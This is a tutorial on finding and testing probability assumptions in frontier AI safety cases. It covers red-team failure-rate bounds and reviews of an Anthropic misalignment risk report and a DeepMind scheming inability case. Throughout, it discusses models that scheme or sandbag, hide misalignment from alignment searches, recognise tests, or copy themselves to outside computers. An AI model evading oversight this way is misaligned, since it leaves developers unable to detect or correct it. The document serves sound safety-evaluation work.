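# Probability assumptions in AI safety cases: how to find, test and state them

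## Safety cases, likelihoods and the assumptions inside a risk number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write them for their regulators, and since 2024 developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started writing them too. Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests. A team attacks the model and counts how often the attacks succeed, or gives it tasks that a dangerous system could do and counts how many it completes. Drawing a conclusion about safety from these counts requires a probability assumption about how likely the results would be from a safe system and how likely from a dangerous one. A likelihood model is the rule that supplies those two probabilities. Published cases often don't state which likelihood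 model they use, even though a different one can change the final risk figure a hundredfold on the same data.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four components. The scope fixes the system and its conditions of use, and the objectives fix what counts as safe enough. Arguments show that the system meets the objectives, and evidence supports the arguments. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument. An objective can be very exact, as in the paper's illustrative sketch, where risk becomes unacceptable when the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year.

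*Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. ONR also expects the case to state its assumptions and limitations.

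*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts for AI safety cases, where a typical claim is that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks and it completes none. The evidence is the count of zero, and the claim is that the model cannot help with a real attack. The argument linking them is often a single sentence: a model with the ability would have completed some of the tasks. That is a statement about probability, and the claim can be no better supported than that statement.

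Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required every plant to obtain a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions calls for an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Disasters led other industries to adopt the idea. After a chemical plant explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and another disaster struck Seveso, Italy, in 1976, new rules required manufacturers to write safety reports on their sites. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

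Regulators had reasons to prefer safety arguments to detailed rules. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) explains that such rules reflect the best practice at the time they were written, and that when an accident happens despite compliance, people blame the rules. Explicit requirements for software safety cases came later, first in a revised British defence standard in 1997.

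A safety case can also mislead. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although a safety case from 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40 percent of the risks in that safety case, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing it. Haddon-Cave also found that people writing military safety cases at the time argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe. An unexamined likelihood model can repeat that error in numerical form. If its author assumes that testing would have exposed a dangerous system, any clean test will seem to prove safety.

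In his Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave also complained of length and obscurity, and the complaint persists. ONR replaced two older guides with its present one to cut complexity and duplication (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

Work on safety cases for frontier AI gathered pace in 2024. That August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It noted that two developers already had something similar in their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a higher tier of model, and Google DeepMind planned a safety case with red-team validation. In November, AISI added a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. By September 2025, DeepMind required safety case reviews before external release,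 and before large internal rollouts, of models past certain capability thresholds, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In September 2026, OpenAI argued for a requirement earlier in a model's development, with developers having to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

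AI developers rely more on testing than those industries do. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design a reactor to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly start at release and rest on the developer having looked for problems and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step among many. The objection is fair, and it also has a statistical basis, because the strength of an argument from a search that found nothing depends on what the search would have found if there had been a problem. AISI made the same point about red teams, the people a developer asks to break its safeguards. Their failure is useful evidence only alongside a positive argument that they had the skill and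 the incentive to succeed.

### What a clean test is worth

A likelihood is the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis about the system. With two hypotheses, "dangerous" and "safe", the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio well below 1 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

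Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

odds of danger after the test = odds of danger before the test × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 100 prompts that ask for help with a crime, and the model refuses them all. The model is "dangerous" if it would comply with 5 percent of such prompts, averaged over everything the tester might have sent, and "safe" if it would comply with none. Before the test, a reviewer put the probability that the model was dangerous at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

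Suppose first that the tester wrote every prompt separately, and that success with one prompt does not make success with another more likely. A dangerous model refuses each prompt with probability 0.95, so it refuses all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.006. A safe model is certain to refuse all 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.006, which lowers the odds of danger from 0.25 to about 0.0015 and the reviewer's probability of danger from 20 percent to about 0.15 percent.

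Now suppose the tester wrote one prompt and made the other 99 by swapping names and places, and that a dangerous model either refuses all 100 or complies with all 100. Suppose also that 5 percent of the batches the tester might have written would have worked. Each prompt still has a 5 percent chance of success, but the probability that a dangerous model refuses all 100 is now 0.95. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95, and the reviewer's probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 20 percent to about 19, even though the test result is the same 100 refusals as in the first case.

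The figure of 0.006 is the probability of a clean sheet *given* a dangerous model, not the probability that the model is dangerous. The latter also depends on the reviewer's starting point. Someone who began at 90 percent would end at about 5 percent with the same ratio of 0.006. This is a good reason for a safety case to report the likelihood ratio and its assumptions separately from any final probability, so that readers with different starting points can each apply the ratio.

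### Four choices in every likelihood model

The two calculations differ only in whether they assume that prompts succeed or fail together. Any likelihood model for test results includes assumptions about three other matters, whether or not its author notices them.

One assumption is the trial unit, meaning what counts as a single test. Checking a red-team failure rate begins with this choice. If the tester had written ten families of ten related prompts, there would be 100 trials if the unit is a prompt, but only ten if it is a family. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so an analyst might count responses instead. A whole red-team campaign can also be one trial, and that is probably the right unit for a claim that no determined attacker will get through.

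The risk estimate also depends on how the tester sampled the trials. The 5 percent in the example was an average over everything the tester might have sent, and a count of failures estimates that average only if the tester drew prompts from the full range by a known random procedure. Red-teamers rarely do this. They look for weak spots, follow up on prompts that partly work and drop those that don't, which can overstate the everyday failure rate and can also miss the one attack that matters. The check on red-team failure rates also tests this sampling choice. The choice matters again in forecasts from few attempts to many, where the rare prompts that a small sample misses may account for most of the harm.

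The two calculations differed because they made different assumptions about dependence between trials. The usual measure of dependence is the intra-cluster correlation, which runs from 0, when results within a group of similar trials are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. The separately written prompts had a correlation of 0 and the reworded ones a correlation of 1. Real test sets tend to fall in between, and the red-team check measures where. Safeguards can also depend on each other. If an input filter and an output monitor each miss one attack in 100, both miss the same attack one time in 10,000 only if their misses are unrelated. A disguise that gets past both could raise that rate to one in 100, and the check on independence between safeguards tests for such shared weaknesses.

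The remaining choice concerns how test conditions relate to use. In the example with separately written prompts, suppose a dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of recognising the test, in which case it refuses everything. The probability of a clean result from a dangerous model is then 0.6 plus 0.4 times 0.006, or about 0.60, and the reviewer ends with a 13 percent probability that the model is dangerous instead of 0.15 percent. Researchers call such recognition evaluation awareness, and it belongs to the check on whether a test would catch a dangerous model at all. The check on the step from test conditions to deployment covers more ordinary mismatches, such as real users holding longer conversations, writing in other languages or connecting the model to tools that the tester never tried.

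### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even if a tester made all four choices correctly, the results would still vary by chance. A model with a 5 percent chance of complying with each of 100 independent prompts will comply with five on average, but it might comply with two or nine in a given run, and in about one run in 170 it will comply with none.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in an accepted likelihood model. The example stipulated a failure rate of 5 percent, but a real tester doesn't know the rate. If it were 1 percent, a test of 100 independent prompts would produce no failures 37 percent of the time, so seeing no failures does little to rule out a rate that low.

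Model uncertainty is doubt about the likelihood model, such as whether the prompts were independent or whether the system behaved in the test as it does in use. "Model" here means the probability model, not the AI model under test.

An ordinary confidence interval covers chance variation and parameter uncertainty. To compute one at 95 percent confidence, the analyst assumes a likelihood model and rules out every failure rate at which so few failures would occur less than one time in 20. For 100 independent prompts with no failures, this rules out rates above about 3 percent (the section on checking a red-team failure rate gives the formula). The one-in-20 threshold allows for chance variation, and the range of remaining rates expresses parameter uncertainty. No step in the calculation tests the likelihood model it assumes.

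For the reworded prompts, the 100 refusals amount to one trial, so the same procedure rules out only rates above 95 percent. The upper bound is therefore 3 percent if the analyst treats the prompts as independent and 95 percent if the analyst treats them as one trial. Both bounds carry 95 percent confidence, and the analyst can't tell from either calculation which one to report. A longer test can make the error worse. With 10,000 rewordings of the same prompt, an analyst who wrongly treats them as independent will report a bound of 0.03 percent, although the correct bound is still 95 percent.

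Model uncertainty therefore has to enter the safety case somewhere else. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish a probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. Their example is a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and has been right 19 times in 20. The 95 percent describes the forecasting process and is separate from any probability in the forecast. Doubt about a likelihood model is also doubt about the process, and it accumulates quickly. They examined a fragment of a cyber-misuse safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95 percent confidence overall required about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. They suspect that such levels would be very hard to reach. If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of the four choices in a likelihood model, and the doubts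 are unrelated, the reviewer should by the same arithmetic be about 66 percent sure that all four are right.

Reliability engineers, who estimate how often systems fail, met this problem decades ago and have methods for it. Bloomfield and Bishop recall that research published in 1993 put the limit on what testing could support at around 10⁻⁴. They add that this figure left out "assumption doubt", which an analyst might now make explicit. The omission matters most when the target is small. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, sets a threshold of one in ten million a year. If there is a 1 percent chance that the likelihood model is wrong, and the yearly risk in that case is one in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of one in 100,000. That is a hundred times the threshold, however good the test results look.

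## Finding the probability claims in a safety case

Before testing a likelihood model, a reviewer has to find it. The author has usually written down only conclusions that depend on it, expressed as counts, pass marks and words such as "unlikely". The reviewer can work back from each of these to the probability the author must have assumed. This takes three readings of the text.

### The reading procedure

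The first reading is for marking every number, probability word and pass/fail threshold. Some probability words are easy to miss. "Cannot" means a probability of zero. "A requires B" and "A only if B" both mean that A has a probability of zero when B is false. "Would have been detected" means a probability close to one, and "robust" or "sufficient" usually replaces a probability that the author never worked out.

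On the second reading, the reader rewrites each marked passage to begin "the probability of this result if the system were dangerous is...". This is the numerator of the likelihood ratio, and authors tend to leave it out because they are usually thinking about how a safe system would behave. Some passages can't be rewritten this way. A passage that reports no result may be a prior belief, which is legitimate if the author labels it as one. Often, though, the rewrite fails because the author never described a dangerous system, so no result can count for or against the system being dangerous.

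On the third reading, the reader checks each rewritten passage for the four choices: the trial unit, how the tester sampled the trials, the dependence between them, and how test conditions relate to use. The reader notes whether the author stated each choice, implied it or left it out. For example, an author who quotes an ordinary confidence interval has implied that the trials were independent, perhaps without thinking about it.

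Here is an invented sentence from a cyber safety case: "The model solved 2 of 20 attack tasks, well under our threshold of 10, so it is unlikely to give attackers significant help." The reader should mark the count, the threshold, "unlikely" and "significant". To rewrite the sentence, the reader also needs a description of a dangerous model, which the author has not given. Suppose that a model able to solve 30 percent of such tasks would already be useful to an attacker. If success on one task does not affect success on another, that model would score under 10 about 95 percent of the time, so passing the threshold is almost no evidence of safety. The score of 2 is much better evidence, because that model would solve two tasks or fewer only about 3.5 percent of the time. Passing the threshold would be stronger evidence if a model had to solve 60 percent of the tasks to be dangerous, because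 such a model would pass only 13 percent of the time.

The author implies only one of the four choices, that a trial is a task. The sentence doesn't indicate how the tester picked the 20 tasks, whether they resemble each other, or how they relate to what attackers do. The 3.5 percent figure depends on the assumption that the tasks don't resemble each other. A reviewer would ask about all three omissions, and also how capable a dangerous model is.

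### The risk decomposition in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Real cases are longer and more careful than that sentence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is good to practise on because it sets out its reasoning more explicitly than most. It is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July 2026. Its longest argument is about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The argument covers two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one that Anthropic calls Model 2.

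Anthropic wants to bound the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. It lists eight pathways to such harm, including backdoors in code, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference with government decisions. Claim 7 separately covers harm by any route not on the list, and Claim 8 covers harm from misalignment that a person or another AI model engineers on purpose. The remaining harm comes from misalignment that arises by itself in training and acts through one of the eight pathways.

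Anthropic splits this remainder into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company has already seen in its models. Unknown severe misalignment is pervasive if it would show across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent if it would show only on particular ones. The same formula applies to each kind:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm it would do × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

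The total is the sum of the three products. Anthropic's ratings for the factors are as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Harm | Unmitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

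The layout shows a reviewer which claims matter most. Pervasive misalignment has no harm rating, and Anthropic is only mildly confident of mitigating it, so almost everything in that row depends on Claim 3. Suppose the harm would be a full catastrophe and the mitigations would fail to prevent it 30 percent of the time. A 1 percent probability of occurrence would then leave a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on whether "very low" means 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

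Anthropic states all eight claims without figures, and uses stronger adjectives for the higher-level claims than for the sub-claims that support them. Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four sub-claims. In two of them, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models (3.1) and on the alignment assessment, a set of tests and searches for bad behaviour (3.4). In the other two, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", based on experiments with deliberately bad training (3.2) and on a look at how the company trained these particular models (3.3). Combining these four ratings into "very unlikely" amounts to multiplying probabilities without giving numbers, which is valid if the four arguments would fail for unrelated reasons.

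Claim 3.4 also shows why the second reading is useful. Anthropic says misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". This is the probability of misalignment given the assessment's result, which depends partly on how likely the company thought misalignment was beforehand. The rewritten claim is instead about the probability that the assessment would have found nothing worse than it did if one of these models were severely and pervasively misaligned.

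The four choices are harder to determine here than in a red-team count. For Claim 3.1, the natural trial unit is a whole model. Anthropic trained several earlier models and saw no severe pervasive misalignment in any of them. The argument carries over to the new models, including Mythos 5, because the company trained them in similar ways. But that similarity also makes the earlier models dependent trials. If one of them had a problem that Anthropic's methods could not detect, the others probably had it too, so a whole series of models might provide little more evidence than one.

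### The claim that makes silence informative

Most of this depends on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines these as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate models and limit what they do. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its developer without leaving evidence the developer would notice.

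Claim 1 rates none of the factors in the table. It is included because many of the other claims rely on not having found something, and if models can hide misalignment, those searches would have found nothing anyway. In Claim 2, Anthropic treats the known misbehaviour as mild partly because it has seen no sign of covert misalignment behind it. Claim 3.1 depends on the company having been able to notice any severe misalignment in earlier models, and Claim 3.4 depends on the assessment having been able to detect it. Claim 4 repeats these arguments for context-dependent misalignment, in a weaker form because rarer behaviour is harder to see. Claim 5 includes an argument that a misaligned model would make repeated attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. The check on independence between safeguards covers that argument.

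An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a search always comes back clean for a safe model and for a misaligned model with covert capabilities, but only 5 percent of the time for a misaligned model without them. If 5 percent of misaligned models have covert capabilities, the probability of a clean search given misalignment is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.10. This is also the likelihood ratio, because the search always comes back clean for a safe model. A clean search would then lower a reviewer's probability of misalignment from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. If 20 percent of misaligned models have covert capabilities, which could also be called "unlikely", the ratio is 0.24 and the reviewer's probability falls only to 5.7 percent.

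The error is larger when the case combines several clean searches. Suppose there are three, and a misaligned model that can't hide has an independent 5 percent chance of passing each one. Multiplying the three ratios of about 0.10 gives about 0.0009, which lowers the reviewer's probability of misalignment to 0.02 percent. But a model that can hide from one search can hide from all three, so the correct ratio is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³, or 0.0501. That gives a probability of 1.2 percent, more than fifty times higher. More searches would hardly lower it, because the ratio can't fall below the 5 percent of misaligned models that hide from every search.

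After the first clean search, a misaligned model has about an even chance of being able to hide, up from 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to the word "unknown" in Anthropic's scheme. Unknown misalignment is by definition the kind that earlier checks did not catch, so covert capabilities should be more common among models that have it than among models in general. Claim 1 is about models in general, but for the likelihood a reviewer needs the probability that a model can hide *if* it is misaligned.

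Claim 3.2 comes closest to measuring any of this. Anthropic has trained models to misbehave pervasively and found the results unsubtle and easy to detect. These models are positive controls, systems known to have the dangerous property, but they test only whether an assessment catches crude misalignment. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, gives the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned research models as one reason the company expects little misalignment. But if researchers can't easily make a subtly misaligned model, they have nothing on which to measure how often their assessment would catch one.

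Alarms can also be absent because the monitoring has a gap. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated screening program) that it had not noticed at the time. The company's rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result. For whatever the gap covered, the absence of alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was equally likely whether or not there was anything to detect.

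Anthropic states the weak assumption in its case, which most safety cases don't do. The first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and another is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The reader still has to work out that a single doubt affects Claims 2 to 5.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the August edition, Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". It says it did so mainly because its uncertainty had grown, and that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Claim 3.2, for example, looked less secure after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic also had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident at AISI involving Mythos 5 when it published the report, so it couldn't count them as clean.

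A developer is right to raise a risk rating when it doubts its own method, and few have done so this visibly. But a single adjective is a poor way to record that doubt, because "low" now covers both the estimated risk and an allowance for error in that estimate, and a reader can't separate them. If next year's rating goes back to "very low", the models may have improved, or the company may have stopped worrying about its methods.

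METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has raised this point more than once. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity (the detection probability), which evaluation awareness might have weakened.

METR's review of the August report followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the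 review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

Those two verdicts are compatible because one rests mostly on the starting point and the other on the likelihood ratio. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. That amounts to saying that a clean result is fairly probable even from a dangerous model, which puts the likelihood ratio closer to 1 than Anthropic's argument requires. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

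So METR accepted the conclusion but gave a different argument for it, based on the model's limited capability. That argument doesn't require knowing the model's motives, but it weakens with each more capable model and eventually stops holding, whereas a good detection method would keep some of its value. Both ratings were "low", so a decision-maker who read only the ratings would miss this difference.

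### DeepMind's scheming inability case

The safety case that Phuong and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in 2025 argues from capability. It claims that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that the model has good aims, which would be harder. The argument combines a theory with a set of test results. The theory is that a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and what setting it is in) before it can do severe harm. From the test results, DeepMind concludes that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

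Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case in a real deployment decision or meant it as research. They praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and about some of the doubts that might defeat it.

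The word to mark on a first reading of DeepMind's theory is "needs", because it sets the probability of severe harm at zero for any model that lacks stealth or situational awareness. DeepMind supports this with another absolute claim, that humans under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents happened without stealth, through access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

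The CrowdStrike example is an adequate counterexample to a probability of exactly zero. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents and that its theory concerns deliberate action. But if an honest mistake got through the controls, a deliberate act made to look like one might too, so the probability can't be exactly zero.

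The reviewers also checked the labels DeepMind had put on its evidence. They found two sources under "expert consensus" on whether severe harm requires situational awareness. At most, these support the milder view that situational awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety. The reviewers found no threat modelling or examples under "threat modelling and examples", only a short paragraph reasoning by analogy from human employees. Such a label can work like a probability word, because it indicates how much confidence to have without giving the grounds.

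For the test results, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues asked essentially the question of the second reading, which is whether those results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They looked at whether the tests captured the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and how far a bad score carried over to deployment. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Support for the situational awareness claims was also moderate for the behaviours tested but weak for deployment, and DeepMind's argument depends on the deployment claims.

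Their criticisms of the tests fall easily under the four choices:

- A trial is apparently one evaluation task, but the unit is unclear in another way, because DeepMind does not specify whether the system under test includes tools, long-term memory and the software around the model.
- DeepMind's own researchers designed the stealth tasks, and the reviewers call the situational awareness suite narrow.
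- The stealth evaluations are less independent than their raw number suggests.
- DeepMind offers no proof that the model was not sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, and "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people.

Sandbagging would also undo the extra assurance of testing two abilities, because a model that deliberately does badly on one suite would do badly on the other too. A model needs both abilities, so failing either suite should be enough to clear it, and failing both would otherwise be stronger evidence.

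An alert threshold in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains another hidden probability claim. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below this threshold, abilities will not grow fast enough for models developed before the next regular test to reach the critical level. The reviewers point out that developers are working to increase some of these abilities, such as situational awareness, because they want a better product.

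Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues asked a question about likelihoods but chose not to put numbers on the answers in their main text, because they thought the numbers would be highly subjective. The items of evidence overlapped and were not independent, so there was no sound way to add them up. More precise addition would also not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to deployment. The two members who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

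The overlap is a good reason not to score each item and multiply the scores, as the three clean searches showed, but the reviewers could still have given a single range for all the evidence together. The objection that a range would be subjective is weaker, because "moderate" and "weak" are subjective too, and a reader who disagrees with them has no calculation to redo. Suppose, for illustration, that moderate support means a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 and weak support a ratio of about 0.7. Someone who started with a 20 percent probability that the model had the ability would end at about 5 percent for the narrow claim and 15 percent for the deployment claim. If the reviewers meant something like this, the tests barely change the probability that matters for the deployment decision. A range would have made this clear, whereas readers can't tell from "moderate" and "weak" what the reviewers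 meant.

### Counts without denominators

Both of these cases contain an argument that a reader can analyse. The documents that developers usually publish with a new model often lack the information needed to construct one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reports a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from frontier developers. Across all nine, only one endpoint, or measured outcome, came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. No endpoint came with the information about dependence that a reader needs to interpret the rate.

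One of the nine is the model card for Claude 2, which shows that two exact counts may not be enough to work out the rate that matters to users. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on exactly four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2 percent. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be recovered because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which is 0.24 to 1.2 percent. If the testers scored prompts by some other rule, that range may not hold. The card also mentions that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of its samples, which is an informal description of intra-cluster correlation for a single prompt.

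Kaur's count is small, and the fuller audit is still to come. The count fits a broader complaint by Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The August report provides some of that structure. But no later event could show that "unlikely" was wrong, whereas if companies stated a figure such as 2 percent for enough models over enough years, those figures could be compared with what happened.

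### Forms to look for

- An adjective from a scale that has no numbers on it, such as "low", "unlikely" or "moderate".
- "Cannot", "needs" or "only if", which a single counterexample refutes.
- The probability of danger given the result, where the argument needs the probability of the result given danger.
- A pass mark, with no word on how often a dangerous model would pass.
- A numerator on its own, or one that counts prompts when the claim is about responses.
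- Several clean searches that one hidden ability would defeat together.
- A label such as "expert consensus" or "threat modelling" with little behind it.
- A key term left undefined, usually "severe harm" or "deployment", so that no one can say what a dangerous system would be.
- A result with no expiry date, which the developer silently extends to the next model.

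## Checking a red-team failure rate

After finding a count in a safety case, a reviewer needs to work out what failure rate it supports. Suppose a team sends a model the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and gets no harmful response. The observed failure rate is zero, but a model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would get the same result 59 percent of the time. The team can therefore report only an upper confidence bound on the rate, and that bound can change tenfold depending on assumptions that can't be seen from the count.

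### The binomial bound

The usual likelihood model is the binomial. It treats the test as n independent trials with failure probability p, which makes the probability of exactly k failures

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The bracket counts the ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. If the tester drew the prompts independently from one population, they need not be equally hard, and p is the average failure rate over that population.

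The exact upper bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur just 5 percent of the time. With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts this gives 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, the figure Kaur reports for a test set of this size. A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials and gives 0.58 percent. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. One failure in 520 would raise the exact bound to 0.91 percent, and two failures to 1.2 percent.

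Many evaluation reports use the textbook margin of error, which is based on a bell curve. When a test finds no failures, that formula gives a margin of exactly zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. A reviewer who sees "0% ± 0%" should recompute the margin with a method that works for zero failures.

The bound also assumes that the team finalized the test before seeing any results. If a developer finds three failures, trains the model to refuse those three prompts and runs the same 520 again, the second run will probably show no failures, even if the model still fails on new prompts. The formula still gives 0.57 percent, but the 520 prompts are no longer a random sample. A reviewer should ask how many earlier runs there were and what the developer changed between them.

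### Prompts that fail together

Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 families of ten, each built around one trick that works either in all ten versions or in none. The team then has 52 independent trials. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/52), or about 5.6 percent, ten times the first figure.

For families that agree only partly, the standard correction is the design effect, which uses the intra-cluster correlation ρ and the number of prompts per family m:

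design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the failure rate equally well. It equals the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of ten prompts, a correlation of only 0.1 within each family gives a design effect of 1.9, so 520 prompts estimate the rate about as well as 274 independent ones.

It is tempting to put 274 into the Clopper-Pearson formula. Kaur advises against this, because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, whereas the bound for a clean sheet depends on the probability of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each family its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) with mean p. If a and b are the two parameters of the curve, then p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b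 + 1), and the probability that a family of m prompts has no failures is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

If p is the failure rate per trial, the probability of seeing no failures in 52 trials is (1 − p)^52, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial |
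|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The shortcut is conservative here, by about a third at a correlation of 0.1 and by more at 0.5. The beta-binomial figures depend on the assumption that a beta distribution fairly describes how failure rates differ between families, which a tester can rarely check.

A tester can do more about the problem before the run than after it. At a correlation of 0.5, arranging the same 520 prompts as 260 families of two would lower the beta-binomial bound from 2.0 to 0.77 percent.

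### Estimating the correlation

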